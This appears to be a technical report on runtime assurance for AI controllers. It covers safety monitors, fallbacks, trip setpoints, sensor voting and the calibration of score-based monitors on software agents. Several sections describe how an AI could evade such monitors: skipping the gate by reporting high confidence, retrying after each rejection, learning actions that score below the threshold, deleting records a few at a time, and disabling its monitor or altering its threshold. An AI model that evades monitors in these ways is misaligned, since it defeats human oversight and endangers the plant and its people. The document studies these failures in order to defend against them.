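A latched monitor keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition holds. Hobbs and colleagues list conditions such as a fixed time, a particular system state, or a human decision. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* uses a minimum "dwell time" under the fallback, long enough for the system to settle before the advanced controller resumes.

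The right condition for returning control to the AI controller depends on why the monitor took over. If a gust of wind pushed a drone towards its limit, a few seconds of stable flight may be enough. If the AI controller gave a dangerous command in calm conditions, the system will settle under the fallback controller, but the AI controller will still have the same fault. A person should find the cause of the reactor trip before resetting it.

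### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has used a monitor of this kind since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 fighter from its pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. According to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), Lockheed Martin and NASA developed it together. Crashes in which a controllable aircraft flies into the ground account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths.

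The system continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a digital terrain map. If the predicted path, with safety buffers, meets the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It releases the controls once the aircraft will clear the terrain. The F-16 version has only this one manoeuvre, which engineers could verify in advance and pilots recognised from their training.

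Its developers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. A system that took control unnecessarily could itself cause an accident, and pilots would stop using it. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off.

To find out how late the system could act, researchers in a 1995 study had pilots fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they derived a limit of 1.5 seconds before a recovery would scrape the ground. An alert pilot would already have pulled up by then, so an intervention after that point is not a nuisance.

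Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The cockpit gave spoken warnings and his instructor called three times over the radio, but the student could not respond. Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. An earlier AFRL article gave 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, so the totals probably differ because they were counted at different times. We cannot calculate a failure rate from these totals because they leave out crashes that the system failed to prevent. They also leave out unnecessary activations. AFRL states that the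 system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths caused by flying into the ground. If 98 per cent were its success rate on demand, the PFD would be 0.02, which is in the SIL 1 band.

The system reached the F-35 fighter in 2019. In May 2026, the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) described it as still being expanded and upgraded on the F-16.

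Auto GCAS is good evidence that a monitor can take control at the last moment and be accepted by the people it overrides. But the untrusted controller it monitors is a human pilot, who can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch helped to build trust, but an AI controller should not be able to turn off its monitor.

### The aviation standard ASTM F3269

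The standards body ASTM International has turned this architecture into a general practice for aircraft. Its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) covers unmanned aircraft with functions that were not developed to the usual aerospace standards, including machine learning. The first edition appeared in 2017. The current edition uses ground collision avoidance as a worked example and has an appendix on a machine-learning autopilot.

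| Role | Term in F3269 | Auto GCAS | Reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted controller | Complex function | Pilot | AI controller |
| Check | Safety monitor | Predicted recovery path compared with terrain | Temperature sensor and logic unit |
| Fallback | Recovery function | Roll wings level and pull up | Close raw-material valves, open cooling |
| Switching point | Safety monitor trigger threshold | Less than 1.5 seconds remaining | 230 °C at the latest |

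F3269 adds an "input manager", which checks incoming data for consistency before the monitor or the fallback uses it. Otherwise, bad data from an untrusted source could corrupt the monitor's check.

Nagarajan and colleagues, who include staff of the US Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing, explain in their paper on the draft of the second edition that the monitor, switch and fallback must meet the same assurance level that the untrusted function would have needed on its own. An AI autopilot whose failure could destroy the aircraft therefore needs a monitor and fallback built to the highest level. The engineering is still demanding, but it applies to much simpler components.

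They also require that, in every condition in which the AI will operate, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a fallback can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, designers must add it or forbid the AI from operating in that condition. For the delivery van, pulling over to the side of the road would not work as a fallback in a tunnel without a hard shoulder, so the company would need another fallback there or a route that avoids such tunnels.

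ASTM says the 2021 edition makes upgrades easier, because a developer can change the untrusted function after certification with few changes to the approval. The practice does not itself grant certification. When ASTM wrote it, aviation authorities had no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with untrusted functions.

### A guarantee for any AI controller

Developers retrain AI controllers often, and repeating a full safety analysis each time would be slow and expensive. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) identifies when this repetition is unnecessary. The paper uses "generator" for anything that proposes actions, such as a trained controller or a language model that writes plans. Before each decision, a gate computes a set of permitted actions. An action is viable if it keeps the system within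 its safety limits and leaves the fallback able to recover.

The result rests on two main assumptions, plus a technical condition that always holds when the list of possible actions is finite. The first is no bypass, meaning that any proposal outside the permitted set engages the fallback and the AI has no other route to the valves. The second is a design-time certificate, meaning that engineers have shown in advance that, whatever the AI proposes, a system running only viable actions or the fallback has a probability of at most η of becoming unsafe.

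Let α_t be an upper limit on the probability that the permitted set at decision t contains even one non-viable action. This limit too must hold for every possible AI. Then, over T decisions,

probability of a safety violation ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η.

If the certificate holds and every permitted set contains only viable actions, each step runs either a viable action or the fallback from a state where it works, so no violation occurs. A violation can therefore occur only if the certificate or at least one permitted set fails. The probability that at least one of these failures occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities.

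No term in the bound describes the AI. The bound therefore still applies if developers retrain the AI, replace it in the middle of a run, or install one that looks for weaknesses in the gate, as long as they do not change the method of estimating the plant's state, the computation of permitted actions, or the fallback. A poor AI controller causes more rejections and more time under the fallback, which reduces production without changing the bound.

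The small errors add up quickly, however. A gate that makes one decision a second makes about 31.5 million a year. Even if each permitted set had a one-in-a-billion chance of containing an unsafe action, the bound for a year would be about 3 per cent. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a deterministic gate that takes the range of states consistent with the measurements and permits only actions that are viable in all of them. The bound then becomes Γ + η, where Γ is the probability that the true state falls outside the range at some point in the run.

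The earlier figure of one damaging event in 400 years for the reactor assumed one demand every two years. A new AI controller could cause far more demands, and the damage rate could then approach the trip's own failure rate of 0.01 a year. Because η must hold for any AI, the company can promise only a rate of one event in 100 years, leaving shared causes aside. It can claim one in 400 years only for a controller whose demand rate it has checked.

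Another limit concerns what the gate can observe. Suppose the sensor reads 210 °C both when the vessel really is at 210 °C and when it is at 235 °C behind a clogged sensor pocket. Continuing to feed the reactor is safe in the first case and dangerous in the second. Wan and colleagues prove that

α + β + δ ≥ 1,

where α is the chance of permitting an unsafe action in the dangerous case, β is the chance of refusing the useful action in the safe case, and δ measures how well the observations tell the two cases apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If δ is zero and the gate permits feeding in 95 per cent of safe cases, it must also permit it in at least 95 per cent of dangerous ones. A cleverer checking program cannot help. The designers need another sensor, a proof that the dangerous case cannot arise, or an action that is safe in both cases.

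The paper is a theoretical draft and reports no experiments. It leaves open how to compute the viable actions, which is the difficult part for most real systems. Hobbs and colleagues also caution that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

### Choosing among many candidates

AI planners often generate many possible actions and use the first or best one that passes a check. Suppose the reactor's controller proposes 20 sequences of commands, and a checker wrongly admits an unsafe one 1 per cent of the time. If all 20 are unsafe and the checker's errors are independent, the probability that it admits at least one is

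1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18.

If a checker has a 1 per cent chance of passing each unsafe candidate and its errors are independent, it has about an 18 per cent chance of passing at least one of 20 unsafe candidates. With only five unsafe candidates, the chance is about 5 per cent. With 50 unsafe candidates and a 5 per cent error rate, it is about 92 per cent. If errors are not assumed to be independent, the chance for 20 unsafe candidates at a 1 per cent error rate can range from 1 per cent, when the checker is wrong about either all of them or none, to 20 per cent, when its errors never coincide.

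An AI can defeat the checker without trying to, by proposing alternatives after each rejection, as many planners normally do. One remedy is to cap the number of attempts and tighten the test. With at most 20 candidates and an error rate of 0.05 per cent for each, the total chance of an error cannot exceed 1 per cent. If the AI can retry without limit, no fixed error rate above zero is low enough.

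Wan and colleagues prefer to compute the whole permitted set before looking at any proposal. If the gate has calculated that every feed rate up to 80 kg a minute is viable, the relevant error rate is the chance that the 80 kg limit is wrong. That chance is the same whether the AI submits 20 proposals or 20,000.

### Why high confidence must not waive the check

Letting the AI controller skip the gate when it reports more than 99 per cent confidence in a command would save time but void the guarantee. The bound has to hold for every possible AI, including one that always reports 100 per cent confidence and so would always skip the gate. Wan and colleagues show that no probability bound below 1 holds under such a rule.

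An AI controller could send unsafe commands past the check without being deceptive. Suppose retraining makes it overconfident, so that it skips the check for 30 per cent of its commands, and one in 1,000 of those is unsafe. At one command a minute, an unchecked unsafe command would reach the valves about every 2.3 days. The retraining would also have changed the plant's safety even though nobody had changed the gate, so the company would have to repeat the safety analysis after every update.

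By contrast, the gate can safely become stricter when the AI reports low confidence. If the AI's report can only remove actions from the permitted set, a false report causes lost production at worst.

### Software agents without a clear safe set

These monitors work best where physics limits what can happen next. The reactor cannot heat faster than 0.5 °C per second, and the van cannot stop in less than its braking distance. A software agent that answers customers, edits files and places orders has no such limit. It can disclose a trade secret in one email, and no fallback can undo the disclosure.

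The gate on the customer database blocks any command that deletes more than a handful of records. An agent could still empty the database by deleting a few records at a time. To prevent this, the gate would need to keep a running total of deletions and identify which ones belong to a legitimate clean-up. Stopping an agent is also more complicated than closing a valve, because the agent may have left other programs running.

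*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) describes a related problem in telephone and data networks. One AI controller may raise throughput while another switches off capacity to save energy. Each decision can be acceptable on its own, but together they can degrade the service. The review found no unified method for checking such combinations during operation. It proposes recording the assumptions behind each decision and rechecking that decision when those assumptions change.

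Even in physical machines, a monitor may depend on concepts that are hard to define. A rule to stop for pedestrians works only if some component recognises pedestrians correctly. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, place a Simplex layer around large general-purpose AI models in vehicles and robots. They acknowledge that the link between sensor data and such concepts is often incomplete in open environments, and they want components to report "unknown" when that link fails. The paper is a research agenda, so it gives no evidence yet that the full design works.

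### Runtime contracts for agents

Designers who cannot define every safe state may still be able to list conditions that must hold before a consequential action. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a "Runtime Assurance Contract" that specifies what the agent may do, which software components it may use, what evidence it must record, and who can review an action and by when. The contract also includes mandatory gates. The agent may act only if every applicable gate passes, and a gate with an unknown result counts as failed.

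Suppose an agent prepares a medication order from an outdated list of a patient's medicines. The order fails the gate that requires current information, so the agent must refresh the list. The next gate requires a qualified clinician to review the order in time. If none is available, the contract requires the agent to wait or stop, and silence never counts as approval. An approval also lapses if the order changes after the review. As in the theorem, low confidence may reduce the agent's authority, but high confidence does not waive any requirement.

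The main alternative is to add up weighted risk scores and block an action when the total reaches a threshold. Zabolotnii tested a published example with weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6. No single warning can reach 0.6, so an action that is certain to violate one rule still goes ahead if the other two signals show no risk.

The tests used constructed cases in which a coding agent tries to change files. The first set contained 87 faulty changes and 87 acceptable ones. The second set, which OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote without seeing the gates' code, contained 79 faulty changes and 45 acceptable ones.

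| Faulty changes | Admitted by contract gates | Admitted by published score | Admitted by best-tuned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, should be blocked (63) | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| First set, should go to review (24) | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Second set (79) | 35 | 78 | 35 |

The zeros in the first set overstate the contract's performance. Its gates initially admitted seven of the 24 changes that needed review, and Zabolotnii then improved the detectors using the same cases. The second set is a better test. Some of the 35 changes admitted there were test artefacts or harmless placeholder passwords, and others involved faults that the gates did not claim to catch. Excluding these, the gates missed 16 of the 62 faults they should have stopped, or 26 per cent (95 per cent interval 17 to 38 per cent).

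The best-tuned score performed exactly like the contract because its threshold was so low that a single warning blocked the action. Mandatory gates prevent a good result on one check from cancelling a bad result on another. If no check detects a fault, neither method will stop it.

Zabolotnii also compared the contract with a separately written program that enforced the same policy and kept the same version and approval records. Across 72 attempted actions in 24 artificial episodes, both matched every label assigned by two AI judges, so the contract showed no advantage over conventional software with the same rules. The study did not test a deployed agent, and none of its episodes reached the case where no reviewer was available.

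## Setting and calibrating the trigger

The reactor's trip must start by the time the vessel reaches 230 °C, but technicians must set it lower because the sensor can be wrong. If the sensor reads 3 °C too low, a trip set to 230 °C starts at a true temperature of 233 °C, and the fastest runaway then heats the vessel to 243 °C. Engineers therefore calculate the setpoint by taking the temperature that causes damage and subtracting an allowance for everything that could make the trip late.

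### From the damage limit to the setpoint

Nuclear regulators have described this calculation in detail. US regulations require automatic protection to be set so that it corrects an abnormal situation before the plant passes a safety limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission explains how to choose this setting in Regulatory Guide 1.105. The current version, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), accepts the industry standard ANSI/ISA 67.04.01-2018 as a suitable method. An earlier draft, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), gives more of the reasoning but never became the agency's official position.

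| Step | Nuclear term | Reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Damage begins | Safety limit | 240 °C |
| Subtract 20 seconds of response at 0.5 °C per second | Analytical limit | 230 °C |
| Subtract 5 °C for measurement error and drift | Limiting setpoint | 225 °C |

The highest permissible setpoint is therefore 225 °C. Technicians may set the trip lower but not higher.

The 5 °C might arise as follows. The sensor has a random error of up to 4 °C, and its reading drifts by up to 1.5 °C every six months. Technicians calibrate it once a year. The 2014 draft adds drift up in a straight line, which gives 3 °C for the year. It allows engineers to combine independent, normally distributed errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, because both are unlikely to be at their worst in the same direction at once:

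√(4² + 3²) = 5 °C.

If a single cause, such as an overheated electronics cabinet, produces both errors, engineers must add them. The allowance then becomes 7 °C and the setpoint falls to 223 °C. Calibrating only every two years would double the drift, raising the combined allowance to 7.2 °C and lowering the setpoint to about 223 °C.

Under the 2018 standard, each random error allowance must cover 95 per cent of the possible errors, with 95 per cent confidence. The confidence level matters because engineers estimate the errors from a limited number of measurements. Half of the remaining errors make the trip start early, so NRC's draft puts the chance of it starting beyond the analytical limit at no more than 2.5 per cent.

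That is still five times the reactor's PFD of 0.005. If every excursion were the fastest possible one, late trips would raise the real PFD to about 0.03. A vessel heating more slowly, at 0.25 °C per second, gains only 5 °C after the trip starts, so the trip can start as late as 235 °C. If errors are normally distributed, the chance of missing that limit is below one in 10,000. The earlier estimate of one damaging event in 400 years therefore assumes that the fastest runaways are rare, and a retrained AI controller could make them more common.

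### Slow sensors and ageing valves

The setpoint also has to allow for delays in the equipment. *Are Your Safeguards Fast Enough to Be Effective?*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, lists hardware and process lags, software delays, measurement error and safety margins. A thermometer inside a thick steel pocket might lag four seconds behind the vessel. In the fastest runaway it would read 2 °C low, so the setpoint would have to fall by another 2 °C. The reactor's sensor is assumed to have no such lag.

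Under a common rule of thumb, a protective function should respond in less than half the time between reaching the setpoint and the damage. The reactor breaks this rule because its response takes 20 seconds, and the fastest runaway goes from 225 °C to 240 °C in 30 seconds. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, calls the rule somewhat arbitrary because it ignores the type of equipment and how long it will be in service. The margin has to cover ageing, since valves stick and deposits slow down sensors. For plants without experience of their own, Dearden suggests allowing for response time to grow by 2 per cent a year in clean service, and by 7 to 10 per cent where fouling is likely.

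The reactor's 30 seconds leave no room for the response to slow, because the 5 °C error allowance takes up 10 and the response takes the other 20. The 225 °C setpoint is therefore valid only if the equipment never takes longer than 20 seconds to respond before it is replaced. If the response time grows by 2 per cent a year for ten years, the equipment has to respond in about 17 seconds when new to stay within that limit. If it takes 20 seconds when new, it will eventually take 24, and the setpoint has to be 223 °C.

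### Placing an alarm below the trip

Process plants often put an alarm below the trip so that an operator can prevent the shutdown. The UK Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* gives the example of a tank that fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. Its floating roof would hit a beam at 19.5 metres. The trip needs two minutes to stop the flow, and the level rises by 0.08 metres in that time, so the trip is set at 19.42 metres. The alarm is 0.2 metres lower, which gives the operator five minutes to respond, and normal filling stops another 0.2 metres below that. Under the guidance, the normal level must be far enough below the alarm that small surges don't set it off.

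The same calculation shows that an alarm is of little use against the reactor's fastest runaway, which heats the vessel by 150 °C in five minutes. To give the operator those five minutes before the trip, the alarm would have to sound at 75 °C, far below the normal operating temperature. If the temperature rises by only 3 °C a minute, an alarm at 210 °C gives the same warning. An alarm can therefore reduce the number of slow excursions that reach the trip, but the trip itself must handle the fastest ones.

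### Checking whether the setpoint has moved

At each calibration, technicians measure the value at which the trip fires. The **as-found tolerance** is the largest change they should expect since the last calibration. Suppose this is 3 °C for the reactor and the trip fires at 221 °C instead of 225 °C. The error is on the safe side, but it is still a warning under NRC's draft, because either the instrument is faulty or the engineers have misjudged how it behaves. The 2021 guide, in line with earlier NRC positions, calls for an immediate evaluation before the instrument returns to service.

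The draft recommends a tolerance that covers 95 per cent of ordinary changes, so about one healthy instrument in 20 will trigger an investigation. Engineers should overestimate errors when they choose the setpoint but underestimate them when they choose this tolerance, because a wide tolerance would hide faults.

### The pressure from false trips

A setpoint of 195 °C would make a late trip very unlikely, but ordinary fluctuations would shut the reactor down repeatedly. Each restart means lost production and gives people another chance to make a mistake. Engineers are then under pressure to raise the setpoint, but NRC's draft says they should strongly avoid doing so at the expense of the error allowance. Better instruments or more frequent calibration can reduce the errors themselves.

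Designers can also delay the trip. In the refining magazine PTQ, Gould (2025) describes plants in which the ordinary control system might recover from a disturbance before any damage occurs. A lower setpoint starts a timer, and a higher one trips the plant at once. Gould says the protection must work even if the control system does nothing.

For the reactor, the timer could start at 215 °C and run for 20 seconds, with an immediate trip at 225 °C. The fastest runaway covers those 10 °C in exactly 20 seconds, so the delay doesn't raise the temperature at which the trip starts. A brief surge to 218 °C no longer causes a shutdown, and a slow climb trips the reactor earlier than a single setpoint at 225 °C would. The AI controller will probably bring the temperature down within the 20 seconds in many cases, but the safety calculation must not include this effect.

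### Voting among sensors

Additional sensors can reduce both missed trips and false ones, depending on how many must agree. In the usual notation, 2oo3 means that two out of three devices must vote for a trip (Kenexis, *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting*, 2018). The right voting arrangement depends on how the equipment fails, how much safety the plant needs, and how often false trips occur and what they cost.

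Requiring only one sensor's vote makes a missed trip unlikely, but any faulty sensor can shut the plant down. Requiring two votes out of two makes a false shutdown unlikely, but any faulty sensor can prevent a trip. With two out of three (2oo3), a single faulty sensor can neither cause a trip nor prevent one. NTNU's course notes distinguish the false activation of a component from that of the whole protective function, and 2oo3 voting keeps a false activation of one sensor from activating the whole function.

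As Lundteigen and Rausand describe in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, the arrangement fails dangerously if a second sensor fails while the first is still out of action. Three sensors form three pairs, so the average PFD is three times the (λτ)²/3 calculated earlier for two independent channels, which gives (λτ)².

PTQ (2024) compares the arrangements using illustrative numbers for independent failures. The other columns in the table add common-cause failures. For missed trips, *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025) adds β times the PFD of a single channel. The table uses a β of 10 per cent and treats false trips the same way.

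| Voting | PFD, independent | PFD, β = 10% | False trips a year, independent | False trips a year, β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1oo2 | 0.00013 | 0.0011 | 0.02 | 0.019 |
| 2oo2 | 0.02 | 0.019 | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| 2oo3 | 0.0004 | 0.0014 | 0.0003 | 0.0013 |

If failures are independent, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1oo2 is a third of that of 2oo3. When common-cause failures are included, the PFD of 2oo3 is only about a quarter higher than that of 1oo2, and 2oo3 produces about one-fifteenth as many false trips. This makes 2oo3 attractive for the reactor's temperature sensors, provided they don't all sit in one pocket that can clog. Voting among three AI models would help much less, because the models often make the same errors.

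### When the trigger is a score

The reactor's trip measures temperature, which is what does the damage. The reactor normally runs 35 °C below the setpoint, a margin seven times the error allowance. A monitor on a software agent usually has no such margin between normal and dangerous behavior. It may be another AI model that scores how suspicious each proposed command looks. Some harmless commands will score higher than some dangerous ones, so any threshold will flag some harmless commands, miss some dangerous ones, or both.

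The **true-positive rate** is the share of dangerous actions that the monitor flags. The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless actions that it flags. Suppose a company's agents take one million actions a day, of which ten are dangerous. The monitor has a true-positive rate of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Each day it produces

10 × 0.9 = 9 true alarms and 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms.

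Fewer than 1 per cent of the alarms are real, although the monitor is right about 99.9 per cent of all actions. In general, if a fraction p of actions is dangerous, the share of alarms that are real is

p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR],

where TPR and FPR are the two rates. Because p is so small, the false-positive rate has by far the larger effect. A perfect true-positive rate would raise the share of real alarms only from 0.9 to 1 per cent. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.001 per cent would raise it to 47 per cent.

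The alarms are still useful because a flagged action is about 900 times as likely to be dangerous as an average one. A slower and more expensive check can therefore examine about 1,000 actions instead of a million. If that check also catches 90 per cent of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, about eight true alarms and ten false ones remain. These figures assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Even then, together they miss almost two of the ten dangerous actions. CISA asks plant operators to know the expected false positives and false negatives of an AI system, and to compare the false positives with the base rate of true positives.

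### Choosing a threshold by cost

A lower threshold catches more dangerous actions and raises more false alarms. Suppose checking a false alarm costs $20. The daily cost of a threshold is then

missed dangerous actions × cost of a miss + false alarms × $20.

The table compares three thresholds for the same monitor at three different costs of a miss.

| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Misses a day | False alarms a day | Daily cost if a miss costs $5,000 | If $50,000 | If $10 million |
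|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.01% | 4 | 100 | $22,000 | $202,000 | $40 million |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 | $25,000 | $70,000 | $10 million |
| Low | 99% | 2% | 0.1 | 20,000 | $400,500 | $405,000 | $1.4 million |

The high threshold is cheapest if a miss costs less than about $6,000, and the low one if a miss costs more than about $420,000. A company therefore doesn't need a precise estimate of the cost of a miss, only a rough idea of the range it falls in. If the monitor's score is a reliable probability, the rule is simpler still: flag an action when its probability of being dangerous exceeds

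cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

With costs of $20 and $50,000, the trigger threshold is a probability of about one in 2,500. Most scores from AI models are not reliable probabilities until someone has compared them with outcomes.

Delay has a cost too, which depends on whether flagged actions wait for the check. Suppose the check takes ten minutes. If the gate holds each flagged action until the check is done, and an hour's delay costs $30, the 1,000 false alarms cost $5,000 a day. If the actions go ahead during the check, and a dangerous one causes $1,000 of damage a minute, the nine that the monitor catches cause $90,000 of damage. Holding flagged actions is better in this case.

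In a physical plant, waiting for better evidence uses up the safety margin. Averaging four temperature readings taken a second apart halves the random noise and lags the fastest runaway by only 0.75 °C. Averaging 100 readings cuts the noise to a tenth, but the lag grows to 25 °C, which is more than the margin between the setpoint and the temperature that causes damage.

*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) argues that average performance is a weak guide in high-stakes operations, because rare events can account for most of the harm. If a miss could kill someone, the company should first fix the highest miss rate it will accept and then look for the threshold with the fewest false alarms within that limit, rather than rely on cost calculations alone. The nuclear method also protects the analytical limit before dealing with false trips.

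### Calibrating a monitor on an AI system

To set a threshold for a given miss rate, developers need examples of dangerous actions. **Conformal calibration** turns such examples into a guarantee without assuming anything about the distribution of the scores:

1. Collect 99 dangerous actions that nobody used to build the monitor.
2. Let the monitor score each one, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
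3. Set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score, and flag every action that scores at least that much.

If the next dangerous action comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls below the threshold is therefore at most 10 in 100. This limit holds even for a poor monitor, which meets it by raising many false alarms.

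The 10 per cent miss rate is an average over all the sets of 99 examples that developers might have collected. With any one set, the real miss rate could easily be 7 or 13 per cent, and more examples would narrow that range. The false alarm rate is easier to calibrate, because a day's records contain almost a million harmless actions.

Zheng and colleagues propose a design for vehicles and robots in which test results are used to calibrate the runtime monitor's thresholds. They also point to recent work that uses conformal bounds to describe how far wrong a perception system can be in different states. Neither this agenda nor *Assured Autonomy*, a conceptual article, gives evidence of how well monitors perform in service once calibrated.

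### When the guarantee lapses

The calculation holds only while new dangerous actions resemble the calibration examples. Suppose the 99 examples all involve deleting records, and the company then gives its agents access to payments. The monitor may miss most fraudulent payments even though the threshold and the agents are unchanged.

If a model update makes harmless commands look more suspicious and the false-positive rate rises to 0.5 per cent, the company will easily notice, because daily alarms jump from about 1,000 to 5,000. A fall in the true-positive rate barely changes the number of alarms. If it drops from 90 to 45 per cent, alarms fall from about 1,009 to 1,004 a day, while chance alone moves the total by about 30 up or down. The company can detect this loss of half its protection only by sending known dangerous test actions through the monitor.

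An AI system that adapts to the monitor causes a more serious problem. If developers reward an agent for finishing tasks without being flagged, training favours actions that score below the threshold, including dangerous ones, even if the agent does not intend to deceive anyone. Its future dangerous actions are then selected from those the monitor scores too low, so the 99 examples do not represent them. An agent that keeps trying alternatives after each rejection produces a similar selection without retraining.

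A larger sample of old examples cannot fix this problem. Developers can keep the monitor's scores out of the agent's training and collect new examples from people who try to get dangerous actions past the monitor. For the most harmful actions, a fixed limit outside the agent is safer than a score. For example, a gate that blocks every payment above $10,000 works the same way however the agent phrases the request.

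### Recalibrating after a change

The nuclear rules for instruments apply well to AI monitors. The NRC's draft calls for a revised uncertainty analysis when test procedures, calibration intervals or equipment change, unless the plant can show that a late trip has not become more likely. Zheng and colleagues similarly recommend updating the specification of an AI component's inputs, outputs and error bounds when its model, training data or operating conditions change.

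A company should treat the threshold as expired after any update to the agent or the monitor, and after any significant change in the agent's tools or tasks. Until it has measured both error rates again, it can keep the old version running or give the new one fewer permissions. Between updates, it can check the daily alarm count against an expected band, much like an as-found tolerance. With 1,000 expected alarms a day, a band of about 60 on either side would cover 95 per cent of days if the alarms were independent. Real alarms come in clusters, so the company should set the band from its own records. It should investigate an unexpected fall as much as a rise.

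Recalibration also needs data that nobody has used before. Developers should use one set of examples to build the monitor, another to choose the threshold, and a third to measure the result. If they adjust the monitor after seeing the third set, they need a new set to measure it again. For example, Zabolotnii's contract gates missed far more faults in a separate set than in the set used to improve them.

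The team that runs the AI controller should not be able to change the threshold on its own. False alarms slow the team's work every day, while a missed dangerous action may not occur for months, so the team has a steady reason to raise the threshold. One workable rule is that anyone on duty may make the trigger more sensitive, but only someone outside the team may make it less sensitive, and only after seeing new measurements. The AI controller should have no write access to the threshold.

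Changes to a trigger threshold don't have to be slow. Once the NRC has approved a nuclear plant's setpoint control programme, including its calculation method, the plant can revise individual setpoints without a licence amendment each time. The 2014 draft called for methods explicit enough for analysts working separately to reach the same result. An AI company could apply the same test by having two people independently calculate the threshold from the same data before it takes effect.

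### Thresholds for returning to non-AI control

An operator can also use thresholds to take the AI out of control long before the plant needs a trip. CISA and its partner agencies tell operators of critical infrastructure to "identify and deploy thresholds for defaulting back to non-AI systems", for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety thresholds. The December 2025 guidance also calls for:

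- a known good state or thresholds for safe behaviour, so that staff know when to restore a system from backup
- safe operating bounds that reveal drift in the AI or harmful changes to the model
- points at which a person intervenes, triggered by safety thresholds, other sensors or changes of state, where an AI is actively updating control logic
- a way to return every AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control.

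The guidance contains no numerical thresholds and no method for calculating them. For the reactor, a conventional controller could take over if the AI's one-minute temperature forecast is wrong by more than 3 °C for ten minutes, or if the vessel stays above 205 °C for five minutes. These thresholds can be much more sensitive than the trip's, because an unnecessary switch loses some yield but does not shut the plant down. The trip is still needed because in the fastest runaway the vessel would go from 205 to 225 °C in 40 seconds, before the five minutes had passed.

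CISA also says that software safety thresholds can shift from setpoints to anomaly detection for more sophisticated faults as operators gain experience. Anomaly detection could find a failing pump before the temperature rises, but it has the same base-rate problem. A detector that checks the reactor once a second makes 31.5 million checks a year. With a false-positive rate of one in a million per check, it would raise about 32 false alarms a year, compared with one real excursion every two years. It would be better to use the detector to warn the operator or return control to the conventional system, and to keep the fixed trip at 225 °C.

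## Action rules and escalation to people

When a trigger fires, a person or an automated system has to act. An action rule sets out in advance what the alarm means, whether the operator may stop production and whom to call. Without one, the operator has to work these out while, for example, a vessel keeps heating.

### What a usable rule contains

Dai and colleagues recommend linking each signal to a trigger, an action and an authority. In their scheme, crossing a hard threshold narrows what the AI may do, persistent crossings return the system to a conservative policy, and a lasting high-risk state requires a person to authorise each commitment. Every escalation leaves a record of the system's state, the trigger, the action and the reason.

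A usable rule also needs a deadline and a default, because the responsible person may be asleep, busy or out of reach. A restart condition stops the AI from resuming as soon as the reading improves. The reactor's rules might look like this:

| | Reduced AI authority | Alarm | Conventional control | Trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Error in the AI's one-minute temperature forecast | Vessel temperature, from a separate alarm sensor | Forecast error and vessel temperature | Vessel temperature, from the trip's own sensors |
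| Trigger | Above 2 °C for five minutes | 205 °C | Forecast error above 3 °C for ten minutes, or vessel above 205 °C for five minutes | 225 °C |
| Action | A limiter outside the AI caps the feed at 80% of normal | Operator halves the feed by hand | A conventional controller replaces the AI | Valves shut off the raw material and open the cooling fully |
| Responsible | Process engineer on shift | Control-room operator | Control-room operator | Protective function, without anyone's consent |
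| Deadline | 30 minutes to review the AI | Five minutes | Ten minutes to confirm that the temperature is steady or falling | 20 seconds to stop the temperature rise |
| Default if nobody answers | Conventional controller takes over | Conventional controller takes over | Plant begins an orderly shutdown | The trip needs no answer |
| Record | Forecasts, readings, feed limit, engineer's decision | Time of alarm, time and type of response | Readings, time of switch, AI's last commands | Readings, valve movements, peak temperature |
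| Restart | Error below 1 °C for an hour, and the engineer agrees | Below 200 °C for 30 minutes | Engineer has found and corrected the cause | Shift manager and safety engineer have found the cause, and a person resets the trip |

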